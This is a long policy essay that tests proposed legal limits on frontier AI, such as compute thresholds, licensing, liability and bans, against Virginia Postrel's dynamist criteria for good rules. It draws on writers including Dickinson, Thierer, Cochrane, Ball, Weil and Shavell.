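# Dynamist Rules and Hard Limits on Dangerous AI

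## What dynamist rules are, and which AI limits are in question

Virginia Postrel, an American writer, edited the libertarian magazine *Reason* for years. Her 1998 book, *The Future and Its Enemies*, divides political opinion by attitude to the future instead of by left and right. She uses "dynamism" for the view that the future should stay open and emerge from decentralized trial and error, with nobody controlling the result. People who want to stop change or steer it are "stasists". The book predates all the AI systems that lawmakers now want to regulate, and Postrel plainly sympathizes with inventors, so one might expect a dynamist to oppose legal limits on AI automatically.

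That does not follow, because Postrel is not against rules. In *The Bonds of Life*, a Reason article she adapted from the book's chapter on rules, she complains that people who oppose confining laws are soon told they must want chaos. She answers that nobody sensible disputes the need for rules, and that the real question "is what sort of rules are necessary and appropriate." She thinks social life would fall apart if its rules changed unpredictably, just as biological life would if chemistry did.

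A ban on a hazardous kind of AI system might resemble the law against assault, a fixed rule within which people otherwise do as they like. It might also resemble a zoning rule that forbids offices in homes, which Postrel regards as an attempt to keep the world as it is. Which comparison fits depends on her criteria for a good rule, which are fairly specific.

### Five marks of a dynamist rule

Postrel intends her criteria for any system that learns by trial and error, including companies, computer networks and legal orders. First, dynamist rules let people, alone or in groups, act on what they themselves know. Her example is Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and colleagues created in 1985 for owners of the Commodore 64 home computer. The team wrote every rule and could change any of them instantly, but still could not foresee what would happen. They spent weeks building a treasure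 hunt, and one player found a critical clue and finished it in less than a day, before most of the others had properly started. A few players noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while a pawn machine in another region paid 100. They went back and forth between the two for hours, moved up to crystal balls, which cost 18,000 tokens and sold for 30,000, and multiplied Habitat's money supply by five overnight. The operators came to value letting players invent their own games, because the players had a much better idea of what players wanted.

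The story rests on what economists call the knowledge problem, which Postrel takes from Friedrich Hayek. Good decisions depend on knowledge scattered among many people. Much of it concerns local conditions and personal wants, and people can't put a good part of it into words. A central authority cannot gather it, however able or well-meaning its officials. In *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024), Lynne Kiesling applies this to new technology. She argues that because no single body can foresee everything that bears on an invention, the authority to decide belongs with the people on the spot, who can adapt as they go. A rule that respects the knowledge problem is therefore simple and general, and leaves people to decide what to build on it.

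Postrel uses the shipping container to show how general rules work. A container can hold chainsaws or Barbie dolls, and because all containers have the same form, goods can move from train to truck to ship without being unpacked. The internet's transmission protocol, TCP, does the same for data, moving packets between otherwise incompatible networks regardless of their contents. The internet's engineers kept each protocol simple and narrow, expecting other people to combine or modify them in unplanned ways, and the network came to support uses its designers never imagined. For a legal example, Postrel quotes the scholar Richard Epstein, for whom the classical law of contract has one set of rules for any two parties, with no separate sets for landlords and tenants or for the rich and the poor. Such rules govern small units and leave people free to choose what larger structures to build from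 them. They also let a society change through many small adjustments, whereas rules about whole structures tend to allow only wholesale change or none.

People also need to be able to make binding commitments. Postrel borrows an example from the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, who imagines that he owns a button-making machine and knows how to run it, while a friend has the sales contacts. They agree to split the proceeds 60 to 40. If they can't enforce the deal over the long run, the friend will instead go into business with a relative who makes worse buttons, and the better factory will never open. Dynamist rules must therefore support lasting commitments, which requires laws that are clear and stable enough for people to plan around and that hold people to their promises.

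On criticism and competition, Postrel draws on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who treats new firms and investments as "economic experiments." In Rosenberg's account, capitalism spread investment decisions among many people who stood to gain a lot if they were right and lose heavily if they were wrong, and who couldn't stop all their rivals from proving them wrong. In 1970, Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, half the time Toyota took. Toyota's engineers eventually cut its time to three minutes, and American carmakers, who would otherwise have thought this impossible, had to reorganize their own production. Postrel adds that nobody should have the privilege of "conducting experiments insulated from the effects of failure," a condition that matters a good deal for AI. People learn poorly from trial and error when they don't feel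 the effects of their own mistakes.

Postrel's last criterion concerns how rules are layered. The writer Stewart Brand describes a building as six nested layers: the site, the structure, the outer skin, services such as wiring and plumbing, the space plan, and the furniture and other "stuff." The outer layers last longest and constrain the inner ones, which change faster. A well-designed building keeps the layers separate enough that a plumber can fix a pipe without tearing up the foundation. Postrel wants law to be arranged the same way, with a few very general rules that hardly change and, on top of them, many layers of specific rules that groups write for themselves and revise as they learn.

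The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, worked out nested rules of this kind. In the 1970s overfishing was depleting their stocks and causing fights. Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than a decade before settling on a rota that gave each boat two turns a year at every fishing site. The fishers largely enforce it themselves, since anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the boat whose turn it is. The Turkish legislature permitted cooperatives to make such arrangements but did not design the rota, and the local authorities accept the list of assignments each year. Nested rules may even be quite rigid, provided that people who dislike them can go elsewhere. McDonald's, for example, can insist on the same menu everywhere because its customers can eat at other restaurants.

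### What technocrats want from a rule

Postrel splits stasists into reactionaries, whose central value is stability, and technocrats, whose central value is control. Reactionaries want to restore a real or imagined past and keep it in place, while technocrats accept change as long as someone makes it go according to plan. Kiesling notes that technocratic stasis is compatible with economic growth, as long as the growth comes by a known and predictable route. In a passage that the economics blogger DBx praises, Postrel writes that reactionaries want rules that will ban change, while technocrats "want rules that will control outcomes."

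Technocratic rules usually work by fixing categories. A regulator assigns a band of radio spectrum to AM broadcasting, and nobody may then use it for mobile phones. Other such rules hold that offices do not belong in homes, or that five eight-hour days make a full-time job but four ten-hour days do not. Each rule makes permanent a classification that was convenient at one time. A dynamist rule for spectrum might instead define interference, forbid it, and let whoever holds a band use it for anything that does not interfere. Below, "outcome-directing control" refers to the technocratic alternative, a rule that specifies which results, products or firms there should be instead of the terms on which people may act. A review of *The Future and Its Enemies* on the Friesian philosophy site uses older words for the contrast. A nomocracy, or rule of law, sets the rules and accepts whatever results,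 while a teleocracy starts from a chosen result and legislates toward it.

David Gordon, in The Mises Review's *Ask a Silly Question* (1999), thought that Postrel was equivocating over "control." He pointed out that a central body that decides which innovations to pursue need not be hostile to radical ones, and that its defenders could say it tests ideas more severely and comprehensively than a market does. Gordon is right that calling a system controlled doesn't show that it stifles anything, so Postrel's reply has to rely on the knowledge problem. The strength of that reply depends on the kind of knowledge involved. No office can know what haircuts people will want next year, but one with good engineers may well know better than most builders whether a bridge of a certain design will carry a certain load. Much of the argument over AI depends on whether predicting the dangers of a new model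 is more like predicting haircuts or predicting what a bridge will carry.

### Risk to strangers

The five criteria do not specify how much danger one person may create for another. They presuppose that the law protects people and their property. Postrel herself argues that to protect criticism, the authorities have to stop people who would silence critics by force. She notes that British governments did this with the Luddites and later with those who threatened Salman Rushdie, while officials in the segregated American South did not. In a friendly review, *The Future and Its Enemies*, Younkins (1999) reads the whole vision as resting on a libertarian framework in which people are free so long as they do not violate the equal rights of others.

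Assault is easier to judge than the risk of harm. Suppose a factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of poisoning the town next to it. Its owners have attacked nobody, and in most years they will harm nobody. It is unclear from the criteria whether they have violated the townspeople's rights, or whether the town may shut the factory down.

Postrel writes about safety mostly as a pretext for control. Her opening chapter describes federal regulators who require air bags in everyone's car and won't consider a letter from a driver who is simply frightened of them. It also describes how the Food and Drug Administration halted most sales of silicone breast implants in 1992. The agency's commissioner argued that the law required a positive demonstration of safety and that officials did not have to prove the implants unsafe. Postrel describes the scientific evidence of serious health problems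 as nonexistent. She counts the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s among the tools reactionaries can use to slow technology down.

In her talk *The Future of Freedom and High Technology* the following February, Postrel (1999) called stamping out risk one of the most effective ways to impose stasis. Her example was contact lenses. People who sleep in them run 8 to 12 times the usual risk of a corneal ulcer, and she was recovering from her third. She still wanted the lenses on the market, because the development of safer lenses depends on doctors being willing to use the current ones.

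In all of these cases the danger falls on the user of the product. The Reason article opens with twelve rules that Postrel's seven-year-old niece had learned from experience, and these too are mostly about danger to the person who breaks them. Postrel remarks that anyone curious about old mayonnaise may eat it and bear the consequences. Only one of the rules, never to leave a thumbtack where someone will sit on it, is plainly about harm to somebody else.

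Pollution raises the question of harm to strangers. A November article in Reason (1999), which Postrel was then editing, treats such harm as mutual, much as the economist Ronald Coase did in 1960. Smoke from a steel mill harms the people who breathe it, but closing the mill or requiring expensive controls harms the people who buy and sell steel. A March article in Reason (1999) criticizes friends of the free market for treating "do no harm" and the right to private property as absolute principles, when leaves from one person's tree fall in another's yard and a slammed car door jolts someone out of a daydream. In the column *When It Comes to Enforcing Taste, It's Best to Tread Lightly*, Postrel asks whether society should really ban, tax or otherwise deter every action with unpleasant effects on other people, given that nearly everything people do has some. In the book, she argues that if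 every voluntary experiment had to leave everyone else's way of life untouched, there could be no experiments. Gordon, who quotes that passage, calls it a tautology, since there will of course be fewer innovations if people may object to them, and says Postrel needs to argue that the rate of innovation should be as high as possible.

Postrel's side has the stronger argument if the alternative is a ban on all spillovers, which would forbid ugly houses and perhaps barbecues. But showing that the acceptable amount is more than zero doesn't establish what it is. An experiment can also affect people downwind who never agreed to it, even if every participant did. Weighing the smoke against the price of steel assumes that someone can estimate both, and that the people harmed will still be around to complain or collect compensation. Postrel's condition that nobody should experiment while insulated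 from failure suggests that the mill should answer for its damage, but doesn't settle how much smoke is too much. The reviewer in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Enemies of the Stasis*, who admired the book, found useful anecdotes in it but little policy guidance, which seems right at least on this point.

### The limits in dispute

Most proposed limits concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They combine a few basic instruments.

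A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer takes on legal duties. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

A capability threshold is a trigger based on what a model can do, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Someone has to test whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the threshold can be no better than the tests. Several developers have set such thresholds for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published statements of which capabilities they will test for and what they will do when a model has them.

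A threshold determines only who or what a law covers. Those covered could have to publish a report, apply for permission, or go to prison, and it makes little sense to call a threshold dynamist or technocratic without knowing which.

Under licensing, a developer must get permission from an authority before training or releasing a model. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* suggests that having to ask permission may be worse for innovators than obsolete rules, since rules at least provide certainty and people can sometimes work around them.

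A liability rule lets people act without permission and makes them pay for the harm they cause. Courts apply it after the harm occurs, so it affects what people do beforehand only because they might have to pay.

A prohibition forbids an act outright, and no permit or payment can make it legal. It can be narrow, such as a ban on releasing a model that will guide a novice through making a nerve agent, or very broad, such as a ban on training any model above a certain size.

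### Rules and standards

Lawyers use the word "rule" more narrowly than Postrel does. To them, a rule settles in advance what people may do, as in "drive no faster than 65 miles per hour." A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed," names a quality and leaves someone to decide in each case whether a person's conduct had it. Drivers know beforehand what the rule requires, but it forbids some safe driving and allows some unsafe driving. A standard can fit the circumstances much better, but drivers learn what it required of them only when a judge tells them.

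A bright-line limit is a rule in the narrow sense that a stated fact is enough to show someone has crossed it, without weighing circumstances. A compute threshold comes close because it depends on a count. A capability threshold can look like a bright line but contain a standard, because someone has to judge what counts as "real help" with a weapon, at least until the authorities settle on a particular test and score.

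Postrel distrusts official discretion, so a reader might expect her to prefer bright lines everywhere. In the Reason article she argues against the lawyer Philip Howard, whose book *The Death of Common Sense* recommends that bureaucrats use common sense in applying regulations. She replies that officials would need local knowledge to do this well, and that such knowledge takes a long time to acquire and is hard to articulate. Her stories of hairdressers in conflict with state licensing boards support this point. Instead of discretion, she wants "general rules on which actors can depend."

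Generality and precision are different things, however. The air bag mandate was precise, and Postrel treats it as a prime example of technocracy. The duty to take reasonable care, the basis of negligence law, is very vague, yet it applies to everyone, has lasted for generations, and belongs to the same common law as the contracts she admires. In her terms, a bright line around AI could be either dynamist or technocratic, and so could a vaguely worded duty of care.

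### Five questions, and a speed limit

Postrel's criteria describe a whole system of rules. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has applied them to AI, and anyone who wants to try them on a single statute can put them as questions:

1. Does the statute leave people free to act on what they know, or does it put an official's judgment in place of theirs?
2. Does it apply to a generic act or unit, whoever is involved and whatever the purpose, or does it pick out particular products, firms and uses?
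3. Can people tell beforehand what it requires, and count on it for long enough to make commitments and keep them?
4. Does it leave room for critics and new competitors, and do people who get things wrong bear the cost?
5. Can groups make more specific rules of their own beneath it, and leave or replace them?

A highway speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a useful test case. It lets drivers decide where, when and why to travel and in what car, but it overrides their judgment about speed. Someone alone on a dry, straight road at four in the morning may know that 80 would be safe, and will get a ticket anyway. The limit therefore mostly lets people act on their own knowledge. It is generic because it applies equally to a plumber and a senator. Some states set a lower limit for trucks, but they base it on weight and braking distance, not on the type of cargo. A haulage firm can rely on the limit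 when it promises delivery times. The limit gives established carmakers no advantage over new ones, and critics who think it is wrong can cite accident figures from a neighboring state.

Speed limits are hard to fit with nesting. A bus company can set a lower limit for its own drivers, but nobody can choose a higher one without renting a racetrack. Postrel lists traffic laws with company policies and etiquette as specific rules rather than foundational ones, and in her scheme specific rules are acceptable because people can leave them for others. Drivers on the same road can't do that, because each would then be setting the risk for the rest. Her criteria leave out this danger to strangers, which makes a common, compulsory rule necessary here.

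The same omission affects the choice of speed limit. A limit of 5 miles per hour would do about as well on most of the five questions, even though it would end driving as a practical way to travel. It arguably does worse on personal knowledge because it leaves drivers much less to decide, but a limit of 65 also overrules them, and the criteria don't specify how much is too much. Legislators have to judge how many deaths are tolerable in return for faster travel. They can base that judgment on about a century of accident records, but they have nothing comparable for the worst harms that people fear from frontier models.

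## The view that general law is enough and AI-specific limits are technocratic control

Some writers see the lack of experience with frontier models as a reason to pass no special laws about them. Courts already punish people who poison, rob or defraud others, whatever tool they use. These writers consider an AI statute technocratic in Postrel's sense, because legislators must guess where the technology is heading and then hold everyone to the guess. Gregory Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, makes this case at length in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which he describes as "a defense of doing less."

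### Old law for new machines

Dickinson uses "general-purpose law" to mean tort, contract, property and criminal law, along with broad consumer protection statutes. He applies it to chatbots that defame people. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson follows the legal scholar Eugene Volokh in arguing that libel law can cover such a statement even though no human wrote it, because libel has never depended on who composed the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced a libel claim because its directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear." Courts ask whether the defendant published something false and was at fault. A chatbot's developer is therefore liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer learned of it and could have corrected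 it but didn't.

Responsibility for injuries can be harder to assign. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits someone, and nobody can tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems was to blame. Courts faced a similar problem in 1863, when a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a pedestrian in England. The court presumed carelessness because barrels don't ordinarily fall from windows unless someone has been careless. Under this doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, the defendant is left to show that it took adequate care. In 2013 a federal court used similar reasoning to let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyotas proceed, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a specific software bug. Courts could also impose strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove carelessness. Dickinson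 doesn't choose among these options, but he thinks it is enough that judges have long experience with them.

Much of the theory comes from Richard Epstein, whose account of contract law Postrel also quotes. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995), Epstein argues for a legal order of private property and free contract, with redress for anyone wrongfully deprived of either. As Dickinson reports, Epstein thinks contract law can keep up with very fast innovation if legislators don't clutter it with restraints. Even Roman contract law would work today with "a little refurbishing at the edges." People can change how they live and trade because the underlying rules stay the same. This resembles Postrel's picture of a building whose outer layers hardly move, and law of this kind easily meets most of her criteria.

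### How special statutes go wrong

Dickinson's argument against technology-specific statutes starts from the knowledge problem. To write good rules for driverless cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and software. They would also have to know how much risk people in different towns will accept, what they would give up for convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like. He doubts that legislators can master even the science. Researchers have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people, so he sees little hope of wise laws about generative AI.

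However, testers don't need to know anyone's tastes to investigate the scientific question of whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen. The loss to society from restricting the model depends on uses that nobody has invented yet, so Dickinson's skepticism is much more convincing on that question.

A statute also preserves its drafters' assumptions. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government computers, and ten years later extended it to nearly every computer on the internet. The act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access," so once office workers had computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a crime. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate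 for private reasons.

Dickinson presents this as a failure by legislators, but it reflects poorly on judges too. The trouble came from a vague phrase, and lower courts disagreed about its meaning for decades. Elsewhere in the article, he recommends broad standards for fast-moving technology, arguing that courts will work out the details as facts come in. The history of the hacking law suggests that this can take decades.

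Agencies are also slow to correct their own rules, a problem legal scholars call ossification. Before an American agency can issue or revise a rule, its staff must usually prepare economic analyses, satisfy executive-branch reviewers and get ready for lawsuits. Many agencies avoid this process by relying on informal guidance, which is harder for the public to see or contest. Dickinson argues that by the time a rule against one kind of online deception takes effect, the deceivers may have switched to another.

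Large companies have strong reasons to influence the rule's wording. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a firm has far more at stake in the details than any voter does. Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A real estate developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own version first, using some language from lobbyists. The act's definition of personal information threatened many small advertising firms but left the dominant platforms room to argue that their practices fell outside it. The state's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Dickinson grants that the act expanded people's rights and that nobody need have acted in bad faith, since legislators who don't understand an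 industry have to ask the people in it.

He contrasts this with how courts handled elevators. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a hoist above a crowd in New York and had an assistant cut the rope, to show that his brake would catch the platform. Three years later a New York department store installed a passenger elevator, then took it out because customers wouldn't ride in it. When accidents led to lawsuits, judges didn't need a new body of law. They applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care and asked whether the owner had used sound materials and kept the machine safe. Legislatures still soon passed laws specific to elevators. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, or a little over two miles per hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

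These laws are funny, and the operators' union surely liked the licensing law, but other statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson mentions them in his notes and says the main danger of such laws is capture and locking in old designs, rather than unwise safety standards. He doesn't show that lawsuits alone would have put a safety clutch in every building.

### Innovation without asking

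Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, coined the phrase "permissionless innovation" for the default these writers want. People may build and sell new things without approval, and they face legal consequences when they do harm. Thierer applied the idea to AI in *Counterpoint*, a 2018 article with Andrea O'Sullivan. They would rely on existing law, insurance, industry self-regulation and patience, and reserve "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems."

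Their main argument is that regulatory delay causes deaths that are easy to overlook. If a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the victims are visible, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually are not. For driverless cars, they cite a Mercatus Center model in which a 5 percent regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25 percent delay to 112,400. The figures depend on how much safer the cars turn out to be, but exact numbers aren't necessary to the argument, because human drivers were killing about 100 Americans a day.

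One item on O'Sullivan and Thierer's list in *Counterpoint* is to "retain and expand immunities" for intermediaries whose services other people misuse. This fits badly with general law because it is a special exemption for technology companies. If AI developers are to answer to the same law as everyone else, legislators can't also exempt them from it. Dickinson criticizes the best-known American example of such an immunity, Section 230, because it protects websites but not their offline equivalents. He is the more consistent dynamist here, because Postrel holds that nobody should experiment while insulated from failure.

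The economist John Cochrane makes a related case in an essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, quoted at length in the blogger chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law*. Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social effects of a major technology. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without destroying air travel. Aviation safety improved through long experience, and Cochrane expects the same of AI. "There has always been time to learn," he writes. He also lists societies harmed by their own fears, such as China, whose emperors banned oceangoing voyages in 1430.

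Cochrane's airplane example is a better argument for waiting to regulate than for relying on general law. Governments didn't leave aviation to general tort law. They now certify each new airliner design before it may carry passengers, and Cochrane doesn't object to aviation's eventual rules. He and Dickinson agree that legislators should wait, but they could easily disagree about what kind of law should follow.

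Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration on AI, reached a similar position by different reasoning. In Hyperdimensional's *A Classical Liberal Framework for AI Regulation*, most of which he wrote in September 2023, he argues that existing law already covers most human misconduct and that the country needs neither a new set of "AI laws" nor an AI agency. In his view, people learn an invention's uses and problems only as it spreads. For example, nobody in 1990 could have predicted Uber drivers from the World Wide Web.

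Ball introduced the piece by calling compute thresholds "of limited use." As evidence, he cited a method from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, for combining existing models into new ones. If someone can merge a language model with a vision model and get a more capable system for a tiny fraction of the usual computation, a law that applies only above a set number of training operations won't cover it.

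### Changes of mind since 2025

Thierer's requests to Congress have changed more than his beliefs. In April 2025, he proposed in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that lawmakers hold off on regulating AI. That September, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to "act promptly to formulate a clear national policy framework." Both times, he was worried about state law. In other House testimony, he described American innovators as squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" from European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" from the states.

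Wanting a single federal law is odd for someone who believes in decentralized experiment, since fifty state legislatures can try fifty approaches. Thierer's best defense is that state rules are a fair experiment only if people can leave them, and a developer that offers one model to the whole country can't easily avoid California's rules.

Events in 2026 tested these views. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, most visibly among Trump administration officials. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, and the company disabled both for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Thierer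 blamed Anthropic for inviting controls but still condemned the order as a step toward "centralization of control over advanced computation." Two weeks later, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration's supposedly voluntary testing program had become a licensing system in practice.

Thierer also opposes prohibition. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman accuse the sponsors of seeking "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation." Others skeptical of AI-specific limits now seem more willing to compromise. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's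 *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued for light-touch regulation that "addresses core concerns," a position that accepts some AI laws.

Postrel has taken an interest in the subject but has not campaigned on it. Ball was the first guest on her podcast, in *Dean Ball on AI regulation* (Postrel, 2024). Over the following year and a half, the AI pieces in her newsletter were about machine-made "slop" and scammers who use AI to write to authors. In August 2026, in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel* (Lindsey, 2026), she said that AI would change work slowly and in complicated ways, with winners and losers. She also repeated Tocqueville's warning that rules meant to make life fairer can stifle ambition. In these remarks she neither judged limits on frontier models nor suggested that she had changed her mind about rules. But her expectation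 of slow change fits the general-law view, because courts need time.

### A compute trigger under the five questions

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal draft called the Great American AI Act all cover foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The federal draft adds a revenue threshold for developers and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

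The writers above would probably fault such a rule for replacing developers' personal knowledge with legislators' guess about where danger begins. A developer with good reason to think a very large model harmless owes the same duties as one with good reason to worry. Someone who merges small models into a dangerous one may owe nothing.

The compute threshold does better on generality, since it counts operations the same way regardless of who pays for them or what the model is for. But it still singles out one technology. A person who causes a catastrophe with a smaller model, or without AI, falls outside the statute, while homicide law covers all of these cases. The federal revenue threshold narrows the rule further, to firms of a certain size.

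Developers can tell before training whether they will cross the compute threshold, which should appeal to anyone who wants predictable law. But that predictability may not last. A fixed threshold will mean less as training methods improve, and nobody can plan around one that legislators keep changing. The European Union's threshold is already ten times lower than the American one.

On competition, Stigler's followers would expect the largest developers to help write the duties and then meet them more cheaply than their rivals. The revenue threshold partly answers this complaint by sparing small firms, but it makes the law somewhat less general. The penalties depend on whether a developer did its paperwork, not on whether it hurt anybody. On nesting, a developer can adopt stricter rules of its own, but it can escape the statute only by training a smaller model or going elsewhere.

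AI-specific limits do poorly by these criteria, but negligence law would not fully meet them either. A developer can't know what reasonable care in training a frontier model requires until a court decides, perhaps years later. Dickinson concedes that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on unreasonable speed. He accepts the uncertainty because a judge, unlike a legislator, rules after the facts are known. Accepting it makes sense when mistakes are small enough for people to sue over them afterwards.

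### When the injury comes first

Judges decide the disputes that people bring to them, so somebody has to suffer an injury, find out who caused it and prove it in court before the law can adjust. This process suits Dickinson's own cases well, because the mayor, the injured driver and the shopper misled by a fake countdown timer all have a fair idea whom to sue. But suppose a criminal makes a pathogen with a model's help and thousands of people die. Their families would have to show which model the criminal used, that its answers made a difference, and that the developer was legally responsible for what someone else chose to do. Even if they won, the precedent would come too late to prevent those deaths.

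*Res ipsa loquitur* and strict liability meet only part of this objection. They relieve the families of proving carelessness, but they don't help a court work out whether a model contributed and, if so, which one. For losses that nobody can pin on a wrongdoer, Dickinson recommends private insurance, as with car accidents. But insurers can pay for car accidents because only a few customers crash in any one week, whereas an epidemic would strike many at once. The prospect of damages may also make developers more careful beforehand, but this argument depends on a liability rule designed for that purpose. Criminal law covers attempting or planning a murder, so the police could arrest the person with the pathogen if they found out in time, but it imposes no clear duty on a developer who intended no harm.

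Dickinson relies more on history. The English Crown licensed printers and had censors read books before publication, partly because punishment came too late to stop a seditious pamphlet from spreading. People who want governments to approve AI models before release make much the same argument, and the Crown used it to protect itself from critics. That history is a good reason to be wary when an official calls a chatbot's opinions dangerous. But the Crown feared criticism, which Postrel's rules exist to protect, and she would not extend that protection to a working recipe for a pathogen.

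Another reply is that developers find the dangers themselves. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes this point about Mythos, where Anthropic discovered the problem through its own testing and acted on it without a government order. The same piece warns that licensing would leave fewer competitors, and it quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities had often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition." Yet Just Security reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that models should have to undergo testing by qualified outsiders for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control. A cynic could say that he, like the utilities, wants regulation to limit competition. Either way, one company's good conduct is weak evidence about what the next company with such a model will do.

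The uncounted deaths from delay remain a serious reason not to restrict AI broadly. They are a much weaker reason to oppose a narrow limit, such as one on models that explain how to spread a disease, because those models would help few patients.

Several of these writers allow exceptions. O'Sullivan and Thierer accept in *Counterpoint* that "true and immediate threats to society" may need control, and they name killer robots and other existential threats. In 2018 they could treat this as a side issue because they thought strong, self-directing AI was still far away. Someone now has to decide which systems qualify before they cause harm, which takes foresight that these writers otherwise say legislators lack. Cochrane faces the same difficulty with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. In the passages that chandsooran quotes,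 he says this research did need regulating because an engineered virus almost certainly caused the recent pandemic. Scientists still dispute that origin. If Cochrane is right, the experience he wants regulators to wait for came only after millions of people had died.

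## The view that liability qualifies because it prices harm without requiring permission

People who want liability at the center of AI policy argue that a company has a reason to prevent a disaster if it expects to pay for it. Like the defenders of general law, they would let developers build models without asking permission. But they doubt that existing rules will make developers pay enough, so they want legislators or judges to adjust damages until a developer has as much to lose from a catastrophe as everyone else does.

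Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a leading advocate of this view. Three writers had argued that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury, should mostly serve as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people.

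Of the instruments in dispute, liability looks the most dynamist. It protects people and their property, which Postrel's criteria presuppose. The principle that you pay for the damage you do isn't specific to any technology and has lasted for centuries. Developers can choose between more testing, a slower release and a different product, without the government having to know which is best. New competitors can enter without a permit.

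### Negligence and strict liability

Courts can make people pay for accidents in two main ways. Under negligence, injurers pay only if they took less care than the court requires. Under strict liability, they pay for any accident they cause, however careful they were. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) compares the two with a simple model. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is *x* + *p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes that sum.

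Suppose an accident with a new model would cost strangers $100 million, and each release has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A $2 million filter would cut the chance to 5 percent, which is worth the price because it saves $5 million in expected harm. Adding a $2 million test would cut the chance to 4 percent, which isn't worth it because it saves only $1 million more. Under strict liability the company pays for the accidents, so it makes the same calculation and buys the filter but not the test. Under negligence it also buys the filter, provided the court has set that as the standard, because spending $2 million spares it an expected $10 million in damages.

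Strict liability requires a court to know less than negligence does. Under strict liability, a judge has to establish only how much harm occurred and that the defendant caused it. Under negligence, the judge must also determine the best level of care and how much care the defendant took. The knowledge problem therefore arises in court too, because assessing care for a frontier model means knowing which tests and filters were available, what they cost, and how much each would have reduced the danger.

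Negligence also does little to discourage dangerous activities that people carry out carefully. Even with the filter, each release causes $5 million in expected harm. If a release brings the company $4 million, it will go ahead under negligence, since it keeps $2 million after paying for the filter. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $3 million, so it would not release the model.

The law already applies strict liability to some activities. If rubble from your neighbor's dynamite hits you or his pet tiger bites off your hand, he owes you compensation even if he took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses these examples to explain "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. He would include frontier AI development. Chatbots are much too common to qualify, but very few companies train frontier models.

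### Who knows, who pays and who sues

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation is the better tool: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Frontier developers clearly know some things better than officials do, such as what went into a model, what their own tests found and what a given safeguard would cost. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), describes a regulator that can't tell risky firms from safe ones, so it sets a single standard suited to the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care and risky ones too little. Critics make the same complaint about compute thresholds.

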